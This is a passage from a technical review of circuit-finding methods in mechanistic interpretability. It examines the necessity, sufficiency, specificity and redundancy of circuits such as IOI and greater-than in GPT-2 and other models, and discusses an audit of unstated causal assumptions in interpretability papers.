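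Yavuz describes such subsets as alternatives and concludes that the whole group is rarely necessary. "Necessary" here means necessary for the intervention to work, not for the model to give its original answer. The distinction matters because a behavior can have two separate ways to break it without having two separate ways to produce it. In the three-component network with zero ablation, ablating either {K} or {P, B} breaks the behavior, and the two sets don't overlap. But every sufficient circuit needs K and at least one of P and B.

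The neurons' effects in Yavuz's study were also roughly additive. If they were exactly additive and none was negative, two separate subsets could each flip an answer only if the group's total effect was more than twice the answer's original lead. Small leads would then make separate subsets more common, even without any backup. Consistent with this, separate subsets existed for 13 of the 15 questions with a lead below 4 logits, but for only 4 of the 13 with a larger lead. However, Yavuz chose the cutoff after seeing some of the results and treats the pattern as exploratory.

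## Do circuits reported in language models pass both tests?

A researcher can test every subset of three components. Circuits in language models have far too many subsets to test, so researchers instead compare a circuit with the full model or with random circuits. *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs* (Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues, 2024) turned these comparisons into statistical tests and applied them to six published circuits.

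Two of the six circuits belong to compiled transformers, whose correct circuits are known. Researchers had found the other four in trained models. Two of these are in GPT-2 small: the IOI circuit and the greater-than circuit, which completes "The war lasted from the year 1973 to the year 19" with a later year. The other two are in small transformers. One completes argument names in Python documentation, and the other, the induction circuit, continues repeated sequences, such as "Vernon Dursley and Petunia Durs" with "ley".

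### Three strict tests

Shi and colleagues first test whether a circuit is ideal in three respects.

- Equivalence: the circuit should score higher than the full model on 40% to 60% of inputs, so that neither has a clear advantage.
- Independence: after the researcher ablates the circuit, the scores of the rest of the model should be statistically independent of the intact model's scores.
- Minimality: removing any edge should change the circuit's score more than removing an irrelevant edge would. To estimate the effect of an irrelevant edge, the researchers add random paths to the circuit and remove an edge from them.

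The compiled circuits behaved as expected, but the four from trained models mostly failed.

| Circuit | Equivalence | Independence | Minimality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Induction | Fails | Passes | Passes |
| Python documentation | Fails | Fails | Passes |
| IOI | Fails | Fails | Fails |
| Greater-than | Fails | Fails | Fails |

Some of these failures may be minor, because the equivalence test counts how often the circuit outscores the model, not by how much. A circuit that scores 0.01 below the model on every input fails, while one that scores 3 points too high on half the inputs and 3 points too low on the rest passes. The independence test can also pass a circuit that the model doesn't need. This would happen if the rest of the model performed the task equally well on every input, because a constant score is independent of anything.

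A pass is also weak evidence, because a circuit passes whenever the data don't clearly show a violation. Shi and colleagues did not measure how often their equivalence and independence tests miss real violations.

### Comparisons with random circuits

Shi and colleagues also ran easier tests of whether a circuit does better than chance. To test sufficiency, they compared each circuit's faithfulness with that of 100 random circuits. The IOI and greater-than circuits were significantly more faithful than random circuits containing 90% of the model's edges. The other two outperformed random circuits containing 30% of the edges. A large random circuit can do badly if it omits an essential edge.

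To test necessity, they compared the damage from ablating each circuit with the damage from ablating a random circuit of the same size. Ablating each of the four circuits did significantly more damage than ablating random circuits drawn from the rest of the model. The difference was not always significant when the random circuits were drawn from the whole model and so could include parts of the circuit being tested.

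With counterfactual patches, ablating the whole model did less damage than ablating only the IOI or greater-than circuit. This didn't happen with zero ablation, so the result depended on the replacement value. Shi and colleagues conclude that the damage from removing a circuit isn't enough to judge its quality, especially with counterfactual patches.

The greater-than and IOI circuits reproduce the model's behavior much better than random circuits do, but many of their edges aren't necessary even within the circuit. The greater-than circuit remained about as faithful without roughly half of its edges, and the IOI circuit without about 20% of its edges.

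### Necessity without specificity

A component can also be necessary for a task because the model needs it for everything. Li and Subramani tested for this in five language models with 2 to 4 billion parameters, from the Gemma 2, Llama 3.2 and Qwen3 families. Their six tasks were two-digit addition, Boolean logic, IOI, multiple-choice questions about the colors of objects, and two sets of science questions, one easy and one hard.

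They used two methods to estimate each component's effect. EAP-IG averages gradients along a path between the corrupted and clean inputs, and RelP replaces the gradient with a signal from a modified backward pass. For each of 1,000 examples per task, they took the top 10% of components as that example's circuit. The task circuit S contained every component that appeared in at least half of these circuits.

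Li and Subramani then set S to zero and measured accuracy on 200 new examples. Their necessity score subtracts the damage that a random set of components would do:

necessity(S) = (accuracy with the random set ablated − accuracy with S ablated) / accuracy of the intact model.

If accuracy is 100% in the intact model, 80% without the random set and 20% without the circuit, necessity is 0.6. A second measure, the specificity gap, compares the task's own circuit with those of the other five tasks:

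gap(A) = drop on task A without A's circuit − average drop on task A without another task's circuit.

They also measured reuse, the average share of an example's circuit that belongs to the task circuit.

| Components | Method | Median reuse | Average necessity | Average specificity gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heads and MLP blocks | EAP-IG | 88.6% | 0.56 | 0.7 points |
| Heads and MLP blocks | RelP | 78.4% | 0.11 | 5.4 points |
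| MLP neurons | EAP-IG | 3.9% | 0.49 | 29.4 points |
| MLP neurons | RelP | 4.5% | 0.50 | 26.8 points |

Circuits of heads and MLP blocks recur from one example to the next, but ablating another task's circuit hurts performance on a task almost as much as ablating the task's own circuit. Neuron circuits are much more specific to their tasks, but few of their neurons recur across examples. In Gemma 2 2B, each example's circuit has about 24,000 neurons, while the average task circuit has 2,242.

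Knowing that a component is necessary for a task explains little about how a model performs the task unless the component is also specific to it. A mouse needs its lungs to cry, but it needs them for everything else too, so removing them reveals nothing particular about crying. Comparing a circuit with random components doesn't show that the circuit is specific to a task, because a part of the model that every task depends on will do better than random components on every task.

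The random sets also can't fully match some of the circuits. Li and Subramani draw them from outside the circuit and try to include the same number of heads and MLP blocks. But the EAP-IG circuits for addition in Llama-3.2-3B contain all 28 of the model's MLP blocks, which leaves none for the random set. In the two Gemma models, EAP-IG circuits consist almost entirely of MLP blocks and include most of the 26 available. Some of the average necessity of 0.56 may therefore reflect the effect of removing MLP blocks in general. The specificity gap doesn't have this problem because it uses no random sets.

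### Why the circuits overlap

In Llama-3.2-3B, the EAP-IG circuits for all six tasks share 14 MLP blocks and three attention heads. One of these heads attends mostly to the marker at the start of the text. The other two attend to the words that matter for each task.

A shared component may still perform different computations in each task. An MLP block contains thousands of neurons, and different tasks may use different ones, but ablating the block removes them all. The larger specificity gaps for neurons fit this explanation. Addition was the one clear exception among the larger components. When Li and Subramani ablated only the components in the addition circuit that were not also in another task's circuit, addition lost 95% of its accuracy and the other tasks lost 25%.

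The discovery method affects which components are in a circuit more than the task does. For circuits of attention heads and MLP blocks, the EAP-IG and RelP circuits for the same task have an overlap of 0.23, measured as the number of components in both circuits divided by the number in at least one. The EAP-IG circuits for two different tasks have an overlap of 0.56. A claim that "the addition circuit" is necessary therefore depends on how the researcher found the circuit.

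Li and Subramani repeated the experiment on Gemma 2 2B with features from sparse autoencoders, which are small networks trained to reconstruct a model's activations from a few active features. The feature circuits were a tenth the size of the neuron circuits and about as specific, but only slightly more consistent across examples.

An average circuit can miss the features that matter on each prompt, as the IOI results show. Ablating the 256 features that recur across examples left accuracy at 100%. But ablating each example's own top 10% of features lowered the log probability of the right name by 12 to 20, which makes that name at least 160,000 times less likely. Li and Subramani conclude that the shared features represent the sentence template, while the features that pick out the name differ between prompts. If so, the model depends on some set of features for each prompt, but no single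 set is necessary on every prompt.

### Two circuits with 4% overlap

Two circuits that each pass both tests can share almost no edges. *All Circuits Lead to Rome* searched GPT-2 for such pairs, using a demanding version of sufficiency in which the circuit must perform the task with every other edge set to zero.

The search first finds one circuit by gradient descent, then looks for another with a penalty for reusing edges:

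loss = task error + a·(circuit size) + b·(how well the rest of the model does the task) + c·(overlap with the first circuit),

where a, b and c are weights. For IOI it found these two circuits.

| | Circuit A | Circuit B |
|---|---|---|
| Edges | 1,158 | 1,289 |
| Accuracy of the circuit alone | 100% | 100% |
| Accuracy of the model without the circuit | 46.2% | 45.8% |

Accuracy here is the share of prompts on which the right name is more probable than the wrong one, so guessing gives 50%. The circuits have only 96 edges in common, 4.1% of their combined total. On the other tasks, pairs of circuits overlapped by 5% to 11% and had accuracies from 91% to 100%.

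The last row of the table makes it less clear that A and B are separate mechanisms. Removing A leaves 1,193 of B's 1,289 edges in place, yet the model's accuracy falls to chance. Either the 96 shared edges are essential to B, or other edges interfere with what remains of it. The search also favors circuits whose removal breaks the model, so the low accuracy without the circuit is partly a result of how the circuit was selected.

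The paper then found 20 IOI circuits, which averaged 929 edges and 99.6% accuracy. Only 11 edges appeared in all 20, and the paper takes this as evidence that the circuits don't converge on a common core. But 20 random circuits of this size would almost certainly share no edges. The 11 edges alone also get more than 90% of prompts right, which suggests that the circuits do have a small common core.

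### The three-edge circuit

*All Circuits Lead to Rome* reduced the 11 edges to three that still solve 86.7% of IOI prompts. These edges run from the input to the first MLP block, from that block to head 7 in layer 10 (counting from zero), and from that head to the output.

In the full model, removing any one of the three edges leaves accuracy at 99.8% or more, while removing any two lowers it to about 31%, so no single edge is necessary, but every pair is. This is odd for a chain, because removing one edge already breaks it, so removing a second must disrupt something else in the model. Accuracy of 31% is well below chance, which means the damaged model tends to choose the wrong name.

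The circuit probably doesn't show how GPT-2 normally solves the task. Its only attention head is a negative name mover, which lowers the right name's logit in the intact model. In isolation, the head receives information to copy but none about where to attend, so it probably attends evenly to every position. It would then lower the repeated name's logit more than that of the right name, which occurs only once, and the right name would have the higher logit. If so, the circuit is sufficient because ablating everything else changes what the head does.

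Whether the three edges are necessary also depends on how the researcher defines the task. With all three forbidden, the search found no IOI circuit with accuracy above 80%. This suggests, but doesn't prove, that every accurate circuit for the full task needs at least one of them. But when the researchers split the prompts by the order in which the two names first appear, they found good circuits for each half without any of the three edges.

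### One mechanism or many?

Makou and colleagues also found many circuits for one behavior, but concluded that the circuits share a mechanism. They ran ACDC with resample ablation on the copying task three times for each combination of five Pythia models and five conditions (four bands of word frequency and a mixed set), which produced 75 circuits.

Their evidence for a common mechanism starts with the edges that the circuits share. Among the four larger models, edges found in all five conditions retained 67% of the full circuit's accuracy in the smallest but only 14% in the largest. Adding edges found in three or four conditions closed at least 99% of the gap. Edges found in only one condition had 0% accuracy by themselves, and 1% of them reappeared in all three runs.

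A circuit from one run also did about as well on another run's prompts as on its own, with accuracy ratios of 0.99 to 1.02. In a smaller study of subject–verb agreement, edges found in at least three conditions again recovered nearly all of the circuits' accuracy.

An interchange intervention gave similar results. Makou and colleagues copied the residual stream at the final position from a prompt with words of one frequency into a prompt with words of another. In the four larger models, the output matched the source prompt's answer at least 94% of the time. However, the swap worked best in late layers, and in three of the five models it worked best in the last layer. By then, the final position has to contain the answer whatever mechanism produced it, so this result shows only that the answers have the same format.

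To check that their method could detect different mechanisms, they trained small transformers either to copy a word from the prompt or to recall a memorized word, depending on the first token. In six models, separate ablations confirmed that these two rules used different components. Circuits for the same rule overlapped by 0.79 on average, compared with 0.21 for circuits for different rules, and the edges specific to one rule gave no benefit on the other.

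This control shows that the method can distinguish rules that give different answers, but not that it can distinguish two mechanisms that give the same answer, the kind *All Circuits Lead to Rome* reports. Two redundant mechanisms for copying would both work on words of every frequency, so circuits for either one would pass the transfer tests.

### Where the two papers conflict

The papers, which share an author, agree that a discovered circuit is one of several that work, but they explain this differently. *All Circuits Lead to Rome* concludes that GPT-2 contains several distinct mechanisms, all active in normal operation, unlike backup heads, which take over after an ablation. Makou and colleagues conclude that the search algorithm picks different edges of what is functionally the same mechanism.

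Much of the conflict comes from different methods. Only one of the two searches penalizes overlap. *All Circuits Lead to Rome* counts only edges that appear in all 20 circuits, while Makou and colleagues' main result uses edges that appear in at least three of five conditions. The tasks, models and ablations also differ.

How much circuits overlap also depends on the standard used to judge them. ACDC searches for a circuit that preserves the model's probabilities for every possible next token, whereas the searches for low-overlap circuits reward only the right answer. *All Circuits Lead to Rome* compared these two goals using a third algorithm, EdgePruning. The least similar pair of IOI circuits overlapped by 6.4% when only the right answer counted, and by 34% when the circuits had to match all the probabilities. Some of the variety among circuits therefore comes from requiring them to reproduce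 so little of the model's behavior.

Neither set of results shows that the intact model uses two independent mechanisms. A direct test would remove the edges found only in circuit A, keep the shared edges, and check whether the rest of the model still performs the task using B. Makou and colleagues also write that only targeted ablation of several circuits could provide specific evidence of redundancy in the model.

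Both papers do extend Méloux and colleagues' finding of many working circuits from small networks to language models, with up to 1.4 billion parameters.

### Weight-sparse models

Another approach is to train models whose circuits are easier to isolate. *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* fixes most of a model's weights at zero during training, so each neuron has only a few connections. For a set of simple tasks, the resulting circuits were on average about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary models with a similar loss on their training text.

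OpenAI's *Understanding neural networks through sparse circuits* describes one circuit's connections as both sufficient and necessary for closing a string in Python code with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. The circuit uses attention to find the opening mark and copy its type to the last position.

The researchers tested sufficiency by replacing everything outside the circuit with averages and searching for the smallest circuit that kept the task loss low. They tested necessity by ablating the circuit's nodes and leaving the rest of the network intact, which severely impaired performance. The circuits contain a tiny fraction of the nodes, so a general loss of capacity is a less likely explanation for the impairment than it would be for a circuit with 10% of a model's components. But ablating a node also cuts its connections to nodes outside the circuit, so the necessity test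 supports a claim about nodes more directly than OpenAI's claim about the exact connections.

The LessWrong post *weight sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful* mostly reproduced the finding that weight-sparse models have smaller circuits. It also found that zero ablation usually gives much smaller circuits than mean ablation at the same loss, so circuit size depends on the replacement value even in networks designed to be easy to interpret. In one of the post's tasks, the loss compares only the logits for a question mark and a period, so a circuit can pass without reproducing the rest of the model's output.

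*Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* reports that making the weights sparser improves interpretability but reduces capability. Success in these models doesn't show that ordinary language models have equally compact circuits, and the comparison of circuit sizes suggests that they don't for these tasks.

### An audit of unstated assumptions

Results like these support a causal claim only under certain assumptions, which papers often leave out. Lin and Liu (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Must Disclose Identification Assumptions for Causal Claims*, call them identification assumptions, a term from econometrics. For activation patching, they list three:

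- the circuit includes every pathway that causes the behavior
- patching doesn't activate dormant parallel circuits
- the metric captures the behavior the claim is about.

They examined ten well-known interpretability papers, including the original IOI study. None had a section on identification assumptions, although six discussed some of these assumptions. None tested whether its causal claim could be false, but three did a partial sensitivity analysis. Five treated a score such as faithfulness or completeness as support for a causal claim without stating the assumptions that connect the two, and three more did so in part.

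A larger audit of 30 papers is less informative. Again, no paper had a dedicated section, but the two coders read only titles, abstracts and basic publication details, where such a section could hardly appear. The coders also agreed on how well a paper disclosed its assumptions only 57% of the time. Between 19 and 26 papers substituted a score for assumptions, depending on how Lin and Liu resolved the coders' disagreements. Lin and Liu chose the ten papers in the smaller audit deliberately, and they describe that audit as evidence of a gap, not an estimate of how common it is.

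Their criticism of the IOI study is partly unfair. They write that Wang and colleagues never engaged with the possibility of parallel pathways, but Wang and colleagues discovered the backup name movers and proposed their completeness criterion to detect missing pathways. The study does not, however, list which conclusions depend on which assumptions.

Lin and Liu ask authors who make causal claims to do five things:

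1. State in the abstract whether the claim is causal or only about an association.
2. Name the strategy that supports a causal claim.
3. List the assumptions in a numbered section, with the reasons and evidence for each.
4. For each core assumption, test it, analyze what happens if it fails, or state what finding would count against it.
5. Explain how the conclusions would change if the main assumptions were false.

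Lin and Liu don't require a particular theory of causation, and authors who make only descriptive claims could skip the requirements. One objection is that the section could become boilerplate, so they want reviewers to check whether the assumptions and tests have substance. They also provide templates for each type of method.
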